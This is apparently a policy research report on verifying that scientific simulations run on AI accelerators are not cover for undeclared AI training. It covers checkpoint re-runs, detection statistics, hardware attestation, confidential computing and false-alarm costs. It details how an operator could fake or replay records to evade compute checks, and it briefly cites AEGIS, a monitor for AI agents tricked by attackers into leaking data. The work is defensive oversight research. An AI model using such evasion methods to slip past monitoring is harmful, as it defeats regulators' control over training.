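Baker and colleagues, following work by Choi and colleagues on AI training, say a record of declared work should be faithful and unique. A record is faithful if running the declared work produces the recorded results. It is unique if nobody could in practice have made a faithful record without running that work. When a simulation is used as cover, uniqueness depends mainly on how much computing it takes to make the record without running the simulation, because the operator gains chip-hours only if this takes less computing than the simulation would.

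Re-execution tests faithfulness directly, but uniqueness depends on the program. Monrose and colleagues give the example of a calculation whose only output is a single yes or no, which a cheat can guess correctly half the time. A simulation of a turbulent ocean or atmosphere is at the other extreme. Its state consists of billions of numbers, and the only known way to find their values a million steps later is to compute the steps. A coarser model or a neural network could quickly produce a plausible atmosphere, but it would not match the one the declared code produces.

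Simulations that reach a steady state are easier to fake. A simulation of heat spreading through a metal plate, for example, eventually reaches equilibrium, and from then on every checkpoint is the same. An operator could copy that checkpoint a thousand times, and every copy would pass the check. The verifier should therefore give no credit for segments in which nothing changes.

A screening job can also have results that are too easy to guess. Suppose 1% of the molecules bind to a protein, and the operator computes nothing and reports "no" for all of them. Each re-run then has a 99% chance of matching the made-up answer. The record should contain the full calculated result, such as the molecule's position and its binding energy to many digits, not just a yes or no.

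A re-run can also match the record when the code itself is dishonest. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data. A simulation could do the same through its input files, because many climate models read outside data as they run. *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026), for example, drives an ocean and sea-ice model with reconstructed weather for 1958–2019. If an operator hid finished ocean states in the weather files and the code copied them, a re-run would reproduce the record exactly.

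For a public model, the verifier can prevent this by building the program from the published source and downloading its own copy of the weather data. If the code is private, the verifier has to search it for hidden functions. Baker and colleagues argue that this is easier than the usual search for malicious code, because the verifier only needs to find tricks that operate on the declared inputs and can ignore any that those inputs don't trigger.

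### How many segments the verifier must re-run

Let q be the share of segments that are false and n the number that the verifier re-runs. If each false segment fails the comparison, the chance of finding at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

Monrose and colleagues used the same formula, with q as the number of false states divided by the total. For a 95% chance of detection, it gives:

| False share of segments (q) | Re-runs needed (n) |
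|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers do not depend on how long the simulation is, so the method suits very large jobs. It also suits finding large training runs, because an operator has to fake a lot of simulation to free enough compute for one. In the earlier example, the operator declared a simulation of 600,000 H100-hours. Training with 10^23 FLOP needs about 70,000 H100-hours, so the operator would have to fake about 12% of the simulation, and 25 re-runs would give a 95% chance of exposing the fakery.

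The formula counts segments, but the verifier cares about chip-hours. If some segments take much longer than others, the operator could fake only the longest ones. The verifier should therefore choose segments with probability proportional to their declared chip-hours, across all the operator's jobs.

The comparison may also be wrong. If 10% of segments are false and the comparison detects only half of the false ones it checks, the same 95% chance of detection requires 59 re-runs. If it wrongly rejects one honest segment in a thousand, 299 re-runs have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Repeating the failed segment on another machine would show whether a hardware fault caused the failure.

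Re-running randomly chosen segments is unlikely to expose a record made by joining a few genuine simulations. If an operator joins three old simulations into one record of 600 segments, only the two joins are false, and 29 random re-runs have about a 9% chance of hitting either. Baker and colleagues call this "glue-ing" and recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment. For a simulation, the verifier could compare each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, looking for jumps in temperature or total energy too large for the time between them. Shavit adds that a verifier can keep some of its tests secret, much as the IAEA does, since the operator has to submit the record without knowing which tests the verifier will run.

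### The price of short segments

Shorter segments take less computation to re-run but require more checkpoints. The invented climate model from the earlier example has 2 billion cells and runs on 1,000 chips for 25 days. Each checkpoint stores 20 numbers of 8 bytes for every cell, which takes up 320 gigabytes. Shavit expects checkpoints of large AI models to take terabytes.

If the program saves its state once an hour, it writes 600 checkpoints, or 192 terabytes, and each segment represents 1,000 chip-hours. Re-running 29 segments takes nearly 5% of the original computation. To find a false share of 1%, the verifier would have to re-run about 235 segments. (The table gives 299 because its formula allows the verifier to pick the same segment twice.) That is 39% of the original computation, far too much for a routine check. If the program saves its state every six minutes, the same test takes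 just under 5% of the original computation, but the checkpoints fill 1.9 petabytes, and writing them slows the simulation down.

With the fingerprint scheme described earlier, the operator can delete the checkpoints that the verifier doesn't select. For 29 segments, it would keep at most 58 checkpoints, or about 19 terabytes. However, deleting the rest would make it impossible to test every segment later, so the tests for joins, which take little compute, would have to run first.

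### Why an honest re-run can give a different result

Computers round the result of each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In 64-bit arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. When many chips combine their results, the order of addition may vary from one run to the next. On a single device, the standard configuration of the model in *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* reproduces a stored reference run bit for bit, and an automatic test rejects any deviation. On several GPUs, its runs agree only to within rounding error.

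Some large codes can still reproduce a run exactly. According to *HECT* (2020), a paper on testing climate models, two runs of the Community Earth System Model (CESM) are identical if they have the same starting conditions and computing infrastructure. In *The ensemble consistency test*, Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect exact agreement to become harder, and perhaps impossible, as more models move to GPUs.

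Rounding differences would hardly matter if they stayed small, but in a chaotic system they grow. If a difference δ_0 doubles in every interval T, then after time t it is

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

A difference of 10^-14 needs about 46 doublings to reach 1. If it doubles every simulated hour in a climate model, and checkpoints are 12 simulated hours apart, it will be only about 4 × 10^-11 at the next checkpoint, so a false state would stand out. If it doubles every half a picosecond in a molecular simulation (a picosecond is a trillionth of a second), it will reach 1 after about 23 picoseconds, or about 12,000 time steps. At a speed of one simulated microsecond a day, that takes two seconds, and no operator could save checkpoints that often.

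The doubling times here are assumptions, and real growth may be uneven. The verifier would have to measure it for each code.

The operator could avoid the problem by running the code in a mode that fixes the order of every sum, though this would probably slow it down. The re-run would then also need similar chips and the same compiler and software libraries. Volunteer computing projects, which run on the public's home computers, have used a similar rule. *Sabotage-tolerance and trust management in desktop grid computing* (Domingues, Sousa and Silva, 2007) explains that some programs give different numbers on different machines, so the organisers send copies of a task only to computers of the same type.

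Even the number of chips can affect the result. Eight H100s have enough memory to hold the 320-gigabyte state and could run a segment of 100 chip-hours in about half a day. But they would divide the globe into eight regions instead of the 1,000 that the operator's machine used, so they might add numbers in a different order.

Simulations that use random numbers are usually repeatable, because the program calculates those numbers from a seed by a fixed rule. A checkpoint has to include the random-number generator's current state. If each chip has its own sequence, the verifier's machine must reproduce every sequence, even if it has fewer chips.

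### Deciding whether a difference is innocent

Climate scientists face a similar decision whenever they move a model to a new computer or compiler. *Property Testing for Ocean Models* (2025) explains that modellers have no way to check whether a computed ocean is correct, so they insist on bitwise agreement with earlier results where they can get it. Where they can't, *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) recommends testing whether the new results are statistically distinguishable from the old ones. These comparisons also help a verifier, who needs to know only whether the declared code gives the declared result, not whether the science is right.

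The best-developed test of this kind is for CESM. Its developers used to compare new and accepted versions by running long simulations, typically of 400 years, and having climate scientists study the output, as Price-Broncucia and colleagues recount. The ensemble consistency test replaces most of that work:

1. Researchers run the accepted version many times, changing the initial temperatures by around 10^-14 each time.
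2. They measure how far the results of these runs spread.
3. They run the new version a few times.
4. The new version passes if its results fit within the spread.

*Nine time steps* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2018) showed that the test works for the atmosphere after only nine time steps, because the tiny changes have produced enough variety by then. Running so few steps takes little enough computing for a routine check. The result also shows that rounding differences can grow faster at the start than steady doubling would suggest.

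Honest runs can fail the test. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) reports that when the US National Center for Atmospheric Research replaced its supercomputer Yellowstone with Cheyenne, CESM's results from Cheyenne did not fit the ensemble from Yellowstone. Finding the reason took data analysis, climate expertise, experience with the code and intuition. A verifier whose machine differed from the operator's could see a similar mismatch and suspect an honest laboratory. *HECT* warns of the opposite error, since earlier versions of the test condense the output so much that they may miss changes that alter the climate.

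The test also doesn't check what a spot check needs to establish, which is whether one particular state led to another. It accepts any run with the same climate, so it would accept a checkpoint from a completely different run of the same model. The verifier could adapt the test by loading the earlier checkpoint, making several copies with tiny changes and running them all to the next checkpoint. The recorded state should lie within the spread of the copies. While that spread is small, a state from another run would be far outside it.

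This adaptation fails if the segment is so long that the copies no longer resemble one another, which in a molecular simulation would happen within seconds. The operator could save a second state shortly after each ordinary checkpoint so that the verifier re-runs only the short interval between them, but a cheat could then invent each first state, compute the short interval honestly and skip the hours of simulation between one pair of states and the next. For molecular simulations, fixing the order of sums on matching hardware looks like the better option.

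Baker and colleagues also see a choice between eliminating random variation and allowing for it statistically. They cite experiments on AI training in which hardware noise was small compared with the signs of cheating, but none on simulations. A computing centre could do such an experiment fairly easily by re-running segments of real jobs, along with fakes its staff had prepared, and reporting how often the comparison was wrong.

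### Extra work and old results

A successful spot check shows that somebody ran the simulation, but training could still have run alongside it, so the verifier also has to account for all the chip-hours.

Re-running a segment also doesn't show when the simulation was run. An operator could save every checkpoint of a genuine climate run, declare the same run again a year later, and use the chips for training instead. The code would be authentic and each segment would be faithful. The second declaration would fail only on uniqueness, because the operator would be reusing the old record rather than repeating the computation.

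One remedy, suggested by Baker and colleagues, is to make a program's results depend on a value that the verifier supplies, so that the operator cannot have computed them earlier. The CESM ensembles offer a convenient way to do this, although Baker and colleagues do not discuss it. At the start of a run, the verifier could send random temperature changes of about 10^-14. These would be too small to matter to the science, but chaos would spread them through the whole atmosphere, so no old run would match. In a molecular simulation, scientists often draw the atoms' starting velocities at random anyway, so the verifier could supply the seed.

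The method wouldn't work for a simulation that settles down, because the changes would fade. It would also inconvenience a scientist who needs to repeat an earlier run exactly. The scientist would have to provide another form of evidence for the repeat, or the verifier could decline to count its hours as explained.

For screening jobs, the verifier could add items of its own. Domingues and colleagues describe "ringers", test inputs that the organisers hide among the real ones and whose answers they already know. Ringers work only if a cheat can't tell them from real inputs. In early versions of SETI@home, a project that searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, separate test samples were easy to recognise, so a cheat could compute those properly and fake the rest. Domingues and colleagues doubt that anybody can generate convincing ringers automatically for every kind of program.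 Drug screening may be easier, because the verifier can pick its molecules from the same catalogue as the operator.

The other remedy is to make the operator send checkpoint fingerprints promptly, committing it to its results as they appear. A state substituted later would not match its fingerprint. Shavit suggests that AI developers also commit to their settings and data before training starts. A simulation's operator would similarly commit to its code and inputs. Sending regular messages is not a great burden. Volunteers' computers running climateprediction.net tasks, which lasted weeks or months, already sent short progress reports, and Domingues and colleagues proposed adding checkpoint fingerprints to them.

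The operator of a screening job can commit to millions of results with one fingerprint. The program fingerprints each result, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one is left, forming a Merkle tree. After receiving the final fingerprint, the verifier names the items it wants to check. For each one, the operator returns the result and the other fingerprints needed to recompute the final one, about 24 of them for 10 million items. Because the operator has to commit before it learns which items will be checked, it can't compute only those items.

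Commitments limit when the work took place but do not show that it filled the declared time. An operator could receive the verifier's starting value, finish the simulation in three days and release the fingerprints slowly over ten. If the verifier sent new values at unpredictable moments during the run, the operator could not get far ahead, because each later state would depend on the newest value. The operator could still finish each stretch of the simulation early and train until the next value arrived. The verifier would notice this only by comparing the declared time with the time its own re-run took.

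The simulation may also have run on undeclared chips elsewhere, leaving the declared ones free for training. To tie a record to particular chips, Shavit would have each AI chip's built-in software pause the chip at random moments and store a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer would later have to produce those weights and a transcript showing how they were produced. In one calculation, Shavit assumes one fingerprint per chip every ten days. At that rate, 1,000 chips would store 2,500 fingerprints in 25 days. If a tenth of the chips' time went to hidden training, about 250 of those would record part of the hidden model.

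Shavit acknowledges that exempt work such as climate modelling complicates this scheme. One suggestion is for all chips to save occasional snapshots of both memory and code, which the verifier can sort afterwards. A simulation's snapshots would then have to match the state that a re-run reaches at the same point. This could expose even training that shared a chip with the simulation, since the trained model's weights would be in the same memory, but only if the operator cannot tamper with the software that takes the snapshots.

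## What can code attestation prove about a scientific job?

Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine loaded, so the verifier does not have to take the operator's word for it. If a climate model is one fixed program, attestation is good evidence that the declared code started. It is much weaker evidence that no training happened, because many scientific jobs use general-purpose software that could also train an AI model, and some simulations openly include training.

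### How hardware vouches for software

Attestation begins when the machine starts up:

1. Before each piece of software starts, the software already running calculates its hash, or digital fingerprint.
2. The hardware adds the hash to a running record.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs this number and the record with a secret key inside the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, then compares the record with the one that an approved build would give.

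If m is the record, h the hash of the next piece of software and H the hash function, each addition works like this:

$$m_{\text{new}} = H(m_{\text{old}} \,\Vert\, h)$$

The double bar means the two values are joined end to end. Since each record depends on all the earlier ones, nobody can remove an item or change the order without changing the final value.

For a public climate code, the verifier can build the program from its source and calculate the expected hash. It has to use the same compiler, settings and libraries as the operator, because even a harmless difference gives a different hash. (This is why the computing-centre researchers described earlier preferred fuzzy fingerprints.)

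The signed record usually comes from a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates so that even the operating system can't read or alter what is inside. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software with its own operating system. Nvidia extends the protection to GPUs, and the whole arrangement is known as confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on a server with eight B200s. Each GPU starts in a confidential mode, the links between the chips carry encrypted data, and the verifier receives one signed report from the processor and another from the GPU.

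*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a valid report as evidence that the system was launched with approved software. A scientist may start the simulation hours after the launch, so the approved operating system must either record that program too or block any program not on an approved list.

The strength of the proof also depends on who owns the machine. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) proposes that journals use attested runs to confirm that an author's code produced the published results. It recommends cloud machines over the author's own, because authors control the configuration and firmware of their own hardware. For the same reason, attestation is more convincing when an honest computing centre uses it to check its users than when an operator attests to its own work. Researchers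 have repeatedly broken hardware protections of this kind, and Baker and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could break those in current AI chips. *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential virtual machines, finds that even in commercial clouds, customers often have to trust different parties from the ones they might expect.

### Loaded, still running, unable to train

Attestation directly supports the claim that a program was loaded. A verifier might also want to establish that the program ran throughout the declared time or that it cannot train a model, but attestation does not directly support either claim.

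To show that a program ran throughout, the verifier needs evidence from the whole period. Baker and colleagues discuss this problem for firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. They suggest several remedies:

- an update that makes it impossible to switch off the check on firmware at startup
- a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware
- requests for attestation at random times, which the chip has to answer quickly
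- electricity meters that confirm the chip stayed on

These measures would keep the approved firmware in place, but the simulation could still finish early, so the firmware would have to record when each program started and stopped. An operator might withhold some of these records, so Baker and colleagues propose that each chip keep a count of the certificates it has issued. A gap in the count would reveal a missing certificate.

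In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) present AEGIS, a system that checks a job's behaviour while it runs. They built it for scientific computers, to catch AI agents that an attacker has tricked into leaking data. The centre first lists which files, network addresses and tools the job may use. A monitor on each node intercepts the job's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file, and sends signed evidence to a central server. If a job breaks its limits, the server can suspend or end it. In controlled tests, checking jobs against these limits alone caught 75% of attacks, and adding checks for known attack patterns raised this to 100%.

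Li and colleagues did not test simulations, but a centre could use similar limits to check whether a climate job opened anything other than climate data and approved libraries. The monitor wouldn't show what the GPU calculated with that data. Li and colleagues also assume that the centre controls the monitor and the server, so AEGIS can help an honest centre watch its users, but an outside verifier couldn't rely on it to watch a dishonest centre.

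Proving that a program cannot train an AI model is even harder. A hash identifies a program without showing what it can do, so someone has to read the source code and decide. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that an old Fortran ocean model that loads no other code contains no training loop, but three common practices in scientific computing make such a conclusion unsafe.

Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever script it is given, so the attestation has to cover the script and its libraries too, as with the file fingerprints described earlier.

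**Plug-ins.** OpenFOAM, a widely used program for simulating fluids, can load extra libraries that the user names in the input files. The main program's hash stays the same whatever those libraries do.

**Code compiled during the run.** OpenFOAM can also compile small pieces of code that users write into its input files. FESOM2-JAX, the ocean model mentioned earlier, uses the JAX library, which compiles instructions for the chip as the program runs. AI developers also use JAX to train neural networks, so finding it in a job is no reason to suspect or clear that job.

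A verifier could deal with all three by attesting to a complete list of scripts, libraries, compilers and input files, and having the operating system refuse everything else. Code that a known compiler produces from known inputs needs no separate approval. But the list's value depends on how well its contents have been reviewed. A 10-line script that calls a training library is easy to read, but a specialist might need months to review a research code with 500,000 lines and a dozen optional packages.

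### The price of confidential computing on many chips

Asad and Grunseid measured the same jobs on their eight-GPU server with confidential mode on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but they report high costs as well as low ones:

| Work on the B200 server | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running a finished model, well configured | about 1–3% |
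| Running a finished model, poorly configured | 30–40% |
| Training in 16-bit arithmetic, eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model in 8-bit arithmetic, eight GPUs | 24% |

Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic. The slowdown in training comes from encrypting the data that GPUs exchange, and on a single GPU much of the slowdown comes from starting calculations. Sending the GPU a kernel, a small program to execute, takes the processor 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, up from 3.5.

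Neither Asad and Grunseid nor the other benchmark here, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), tested a simulation. The kernel figures suggest that molecular simulations could slow down a lot. At 5,800 steps a second, each step takes about 172 microseconds. If a step needs 20 kernels (an assumed number), sending them one after another in confidential mode would take 314 microseconds, so the simulation would run at little more than half its former speed. The programmer could avoid most of the slowdown by sending the whole step as one package. In a test that imitated a language model, packaging reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

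When a simulation spans many servers, a network card normally reads data directly from a GPU's memory. On the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocks this shortcut, so data has to travel from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to another processor, and into the other GPU. The link between a processor and a GPU carries only about 10 gigabytes a second once encrypted. Asad and Grunseid did not measure jobs on several servers. They expect a new standard for connecting devices, TDISP, to restore the shortcut, but in June 2026 their system still lacked the necessary hardware and driver support.

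The detour might be tolerable for a climate model. In the invented model from earlier, each of 1,000 chips holds 2 million cells and takes about 0.8 seconds to compute a time step. If a chip's cells form a cube, the outer layer that it sends to its neighbours is about 15 megabytes, which takes 1.5 milliseconds over the encrypted link. Receiving the neighbours' values takes another 1.5 milliseconds. Even ten such exchanges per time step would slow the model by only about 4%. A molecular simulation that has to exchange data thousands of times a second has far less time for each exchange.

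Confidential computing can also interfere with other checks. It disables Nvidia's detailed profiling tools, which might have shown whether a job was using the units that suit AI. It changes how long the GPU waits, and therefore its power draw, so a signature check would need new recordings. Baker and colleagues add that encryption could prevent a verifier's network taps from reading the traffic between chips.

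Public science may not need confidential computing. Baker and colleagues treat it as optional, though they require secure boot, which lets a chip start only approved system software. If a climate code and its data are already public, hiding them from the machine's owner has little benefit, and attesting to the software without encrypting the job would avoid most of the slowdown.

### Simulations that train a model as they run

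Some simulations use a neural network but never change it. *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (2025) describes ClimSim-Online, in which a trained network replaces the detailed cloud calculations in E3SM, an American climate model. This is a fairly easy case for attestation because the weights are stored in a file. The verifier can hash that file along with the program and check that nothing in the program updates the weights. The same applies to the ocean simulation built with SmartSim, which calls a network repeatedly during the run, according to *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026).

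In other simulations, training is part of the method. *In Situ Training of Implicit Neural Compressors for Scientific Simulations* (2025) describes a network that learns to compress a simulation's output while the simulation is still producing it. Each new snapshot leads to more optimiser updates. Attestation would correctly show that the job contains a training loop, but the scientists would not dispute that.

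XRePIT, an open-source system for simulating fluids, shows how far attestation can go with such a code. Baral, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *XRePIT*, combined OpenFOAM with a neural network that predicts how air moves when heat drives it. The two take turns:

1. OpenFOAM calculates an initial stretch of the flow, and the network trains on the results.
2. The network takes over. It predicts each state Z from the one before, which is much faster than solving the equations.
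3. After each prediction, the program calculates how badly the result violates the conservation of mass and divides this error by its value at a reference time:

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{R^{\,t}_{\text{mass}}}{R^{\,t_0}_{\text{mass}}}$$

4. When this ratio passes a threshold, OpenFOAM resumes from the last predicted state. Its new results retrain the network, and the cycle repeats.

The combination ran up to 2.91 times as fast as OpenFOAM alone, so scientists have a good reason to use it. An attestation could settle some questions about such a run:

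| Question | Would attestation settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the machine load the published versions of OpenFOAM and XRePIT? | Yes, if the record covers every library |
| Which network did the run start with, and what was the threshold? | Yes, if the record includes the weights and settings files |
| How often did the network retrain? | No, because that depends on how the flow develops |
| Did the training data come from OpenFOAM? | Only if reviewers confirm that the code can't take data from elsewhere |
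| Did the chips do anything else at the same time? | No, unless the system software blocks or records all other jobs |

The settings matter because XRePIT is flexible by design. Baral and colleagues swapped one type of network for another within the same loop, and anybody could put in a larger one. The claim that the program cannot train a model is therefore false for this code. A useful claim would instead be that the program trained only the declared network, on data from the declared simulation.

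Fortunately, the declared training is tiny. In an earlier, manual version of the method, the network retrained for 10 passes through the data on each of about 30 occasions, on a grid with 39,204 interior points. Suppose the network has 100,000 parameters and each retraining uses 10 snapshots (both numbers are invented). At about six operations per parameter for each grid point, the total is

$$6 \times 10^5 \times 39{,}204 \times 10 \times 10 \times 30 \approx 7 \times 10^{13} \text{ FLOP}$$

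An H100 could do that in less than a second. Training a language model at the European Commission's lower threshold would take more than a billion times as much computation, so even a very rough count of operations would distinguish the two.

Larger projects of this kind can still be small by regulatory standards. The experiments in *Learning Where to Simulate* (2026) used about 15,000 GPU-hours on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, to train networks while other processors generated the data. If every hour had gone into efficient 16-bit training on A100s, the total would have been about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifteenth of the lower threshold.

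*The Recycler* (Rao, Berrill and colleagues, 2026) is a harder case because its purpose is to train large models. It runs several simulations of a laser-driven particle accelerator at once, each on 16 GPUs, and streams the results into a network that trains on the same supercomputer. The paper calls the trained network a frontier model, meaning a large model of one area of physics, not a general-purpose chatbot.

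An attestation of the Recycler's code would show that its software can train at scale, which the job's name would already suggest. The training data would be more useful to the verifier, but most of it no longer exists. The simulations produce more data than the file system can hold, so the Recycler passes it to the network, keeps a random selection of samples for reuse, and discards most of the rest. The samples in each batch also depend on which simulations have delivered data by then, so an exact re-run would be difficult.

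As a remedy, the attested software could fingerprint a few random batches as it uses them and record which simulation and time step each came from. The verifier could then re-run those parts of the simulations and compare the data. Neither Rao and colleagues nor the attestation proposals describe such a record, but adding one seems feasible because the Recycler already has a database that tracks its simulations. Checking the shape of the finished network would also be sensible, since a network that takes in blocks of an electromagnetic field is unlikely to be a language model. However, Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could disguise one type of training data as another.

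### Reporting a few facts instead of a whole program

Attestation of a whole program shows a verifier exactly which files the machine loaded, but the verifier then has to work out what those files can do. Alternatively, the chip could report a few facts that limit what training the job could have done, whatever program it ran. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses reports of how much computation a job used and which chips were connected. Such reports would suit scientists who change their code every day, because each new version would not need a new approval.

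A total count of operations does little to distinguish a large simulation from a training run, because the simulation might need as many. A separate count for each number format would be much more useful. If the chips in the earlier example of 600,000 H100-hours of simulation recorded only 10^21 operations in 32-bit and lower formats, no training in those formats could have exceeded 10^21 FLOP. An operator could train in 64-bit arithmetic instead, but at 40% utilisation all 600,000 hours would provide only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is still below the Commission's lower threshold. The verifier could reach this conclusion without seeing any code. The method would fail for electronic-structure programs that use low-precision units for their normal work, and for projects like the Recycler, whose declared training may itself be large.

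The identity of the chips would show whether the simulation ran on the declared machines or on others elsewhere.

Reports of links between chips would help most with science that needs few such links. An ensemble of 50 climate simulations, each on 20 chips, doesn't need fast links between the 50 groups. If the hardware confirmed that no such links existed, the verifier could rule out ordinary training on all 1,000 chips together. A single simulation spread over 1,000 chips would need them connected, as would a training run, and the verifier couldn't use the report to tell the two apart. The report also has to be complete. Baker and colleagues describe an operator who mixes reporting chips with others that keep no records, and suggest that each chip check its neighbours' certificates before exchanging data with them.

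Some of this hardware is already on sale, while other parts exist only on paper:

| Mechanism | State of development |
|---|---|
| Attested virtual machines with a GPU | Available; Google Cloud offers them with H100s |
| Encrypted links between GPUs in one server | Working on B200s, but for secrecy, not as a report to a verifier |
| Certificates that tie a trained model to its code and data | A limited open-source version exists |
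| Certificates for all work, which an operator can't leave out | Outline only |
| Signed operation counts and reports of which chips are connected | Proposals |
| Offline licensing, where a chip needs regular permission to keep working | Proposal |

Reuel and colleagues describe many of the tools in this field as hypothetical and speculative, and that description fits the lower half of the table. An honest cloud company does not need some of these tools. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the records such companies already hold would probably let them estimate how much computing a job used and whether it was a large training run. Finer details, such as the type of training data, would require access to the customer's code and data.

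The missing mechanisms are most needed, and furthest from ready, when the verifier does not trust the machine's owner. O'Gara and colleagues point out that changes to chips take a long time to reach commercial production. Firmware updates might add some reports to existing accelerators, but no supercomputer now in service would have anything that needs new circuits.

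## How much checking would genuine science users have to bear?

Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 genuine scientific jobs and 10 hidden training runs, and detects 95% of the hidden runs. It will catch nine or ten of them. How many scientists it bothers in the process depends on its false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate per job | False alarms | Hidden runs caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
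| 3.06% | 306 | 9 or 10 | 3% |
| 1% | 100 | 9 or 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 or 10 | 49% |

At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, staff would investigate about 32 genuine jobs for every hidden run they caught. If each inquiry took half a day, the false alarms would keep one person busy for about seven months. At a rate of 0.1%, they would take that person a week.

Rahman and Tajdari measured the 3.06% on a mixture of work that included little science, so the figure for a science centre could be much higher or lower. The 1% is closer to a target, since the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives it as an example of the false-alarm probability that nuclear inspectors accept in a statistical test.

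A centre can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it flags a job, but it will then miss more hidden runs. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms to catch every run, and a cloud company to want fewer, to avoid bothering its customers. If they are right, scientists would face more false alarms when a regulator sets the threshold than when a cloud company does.

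### From flagged windows to flagged jobs

Rahman and Tajdari's rate applies to 30-second windows of telemetry, not to whole jobs. A new window starts every 15 seconds, so a job that runs for a day has about 5,760 of them. If errors fall on windows at random, the chance of at least one false flag in N windows is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0306)^N$$

After 25 minutes, or about 100 windows, the chance that a job has had at least one window flagged is 96%. A centre that investigated every flagged window would investigate nearly every job. It could avoid this by investigating a job only once the monitor has flagged, say, half of its windows.

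Waiting doesn't help if the errors all fall on the same jobs. That seems more likely in science, because a code with a training-like rhythm will probably have it every time it runs. The monitor might then flag 3% of jobs throughout their runs and never flag the others, so the same few research groups would have to explain themselves repeatedly.

A low false-positive rate per window can still produce many alarms. In Kimpson's recordings, a classifier that wrongly flagged no more than about 1.5% of text-generation windows raised three alarms in under half an hour, even under the three-in-five rule described earlier. The recording is too short to give a reliable rate. A computing centre choosing a monitor would need to know how many false alarms it raises per job for each of the centre's main codes.

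### Paperwork, delays and slower code

Reading a chip's telemetry places almost no burden on the scientist. Other checks are more burdensome, but none of the verification proposals measures how long scientists would spend on declarations or how long an inquiry would delay their work.

Fifteen minutes of paperwork for each of 10,000 jobs would take 2,500 hours, about a year and a half of one person's work. It would be better to ask for one declaration per project and fill in the rest automatically from usage records, which Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies already keep. IAEA guidance on nuclear safeguards lets a state write "no change" in its annual update if its nuclear sites haven't changed. A research group that runs the same code every year could do the same.

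Losing access would be much worse for genuine users than filling in forms. *Crypto Miner*, from RWTH Aachen's computing centre, outlines a rule for catching cryptocurrency miners, which counts certain processor instructions and flags jobs that use too many. The centre recognises that legitimate software may use the same instructions, and suggests exempting known users and applications or combining the count with other measurements. It lists locking the user out as the remedy for misuse. After a false alarm, a team could lose its running jobs and miss a deadline.

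Staff can usually let a job run while they ask the user about it. In a week, 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could do at most about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP of training, or 2.4% of a 10^25 FLOP run. In the same time, 10,000 chips could complete nearly a quarter of such a run, so the user of a very large job should have only a day or two to answer.

Some checks slow the code itself. If confidential computing slows the earlier climate model by the estimated 4%, the model will need 624,000 chip-hours instead of 600,000. A molecular simulation that runs at half its former speed needs twice the allocation, which few projects could get.

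Checkpoints take time as well as storage space. The climate model's saved state of 320 gigabytes takes about three seconds to write to a file system that accepts 100 gigabytes a second. If the program stops to do this once an hour, it loses less than 0.1% of its time. If it stopped every six minutes and the file system were a tenth as fast, it would lose about 9%. Many simulations save their state anyway, so an inspector should use those checkpoints where possible.

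### What scientists would have to reveal

Code and input files can reveal almost all of a scientist's ideas, far more than power readings do. A team with an unpublished method may fear that a competitor will review it. The team could first send only fingerprints of its files, then open the files if staff have a specific question. The computing centre is a sensible place for that review because the files are already there.

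Patient data needs different protection. Suppose a hospital simulates blood flow through arteries copied from patients' scans. The verifier needs the number of grid cells and time steps to estimate the computing time, but not the patients' names or scans. If the simulation had to be re-run, authorised staff could do it on the machine already approved for the data and report only whether the results matched.

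A manufacturer simulating a new turbine blade has a harder problem, because the secret design is the simulation's input. Nuclear inspectors deal with commercial secrets through "managed access". According to the IAEA glossary, a state can ask for arrangements that protect commercially sensitive information, as long as inspectors can still get credible assurance that nothing is undeclared. At some uranium enrichment plants, inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at short notice under rules designed to protect the technology. They look around, measure radiation, take samples and check seals.

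A similar arrangement for the turbine might let a reviewer watch the program simulate a publicly known blade, record the run's signature, and compare it with the secret job's signature. The signatures might not match closely enough if the two blades need very different grids. The IAEA also has rules against disclosing confidential information it acquires, and scientists would want the same promise from whoever checks their work.

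Classified weapons simulations are even harder to check, and nuclear inspections are a limited precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only on peaceful activities in states without nuclear weapons, so it provides no procedure for inspecting a weapons laboratory. A country's own regulator could send staff with security clearance, but a rival state could not. The rival would also need the mutually trusted machines mentioned earlier to re-run the simulation.

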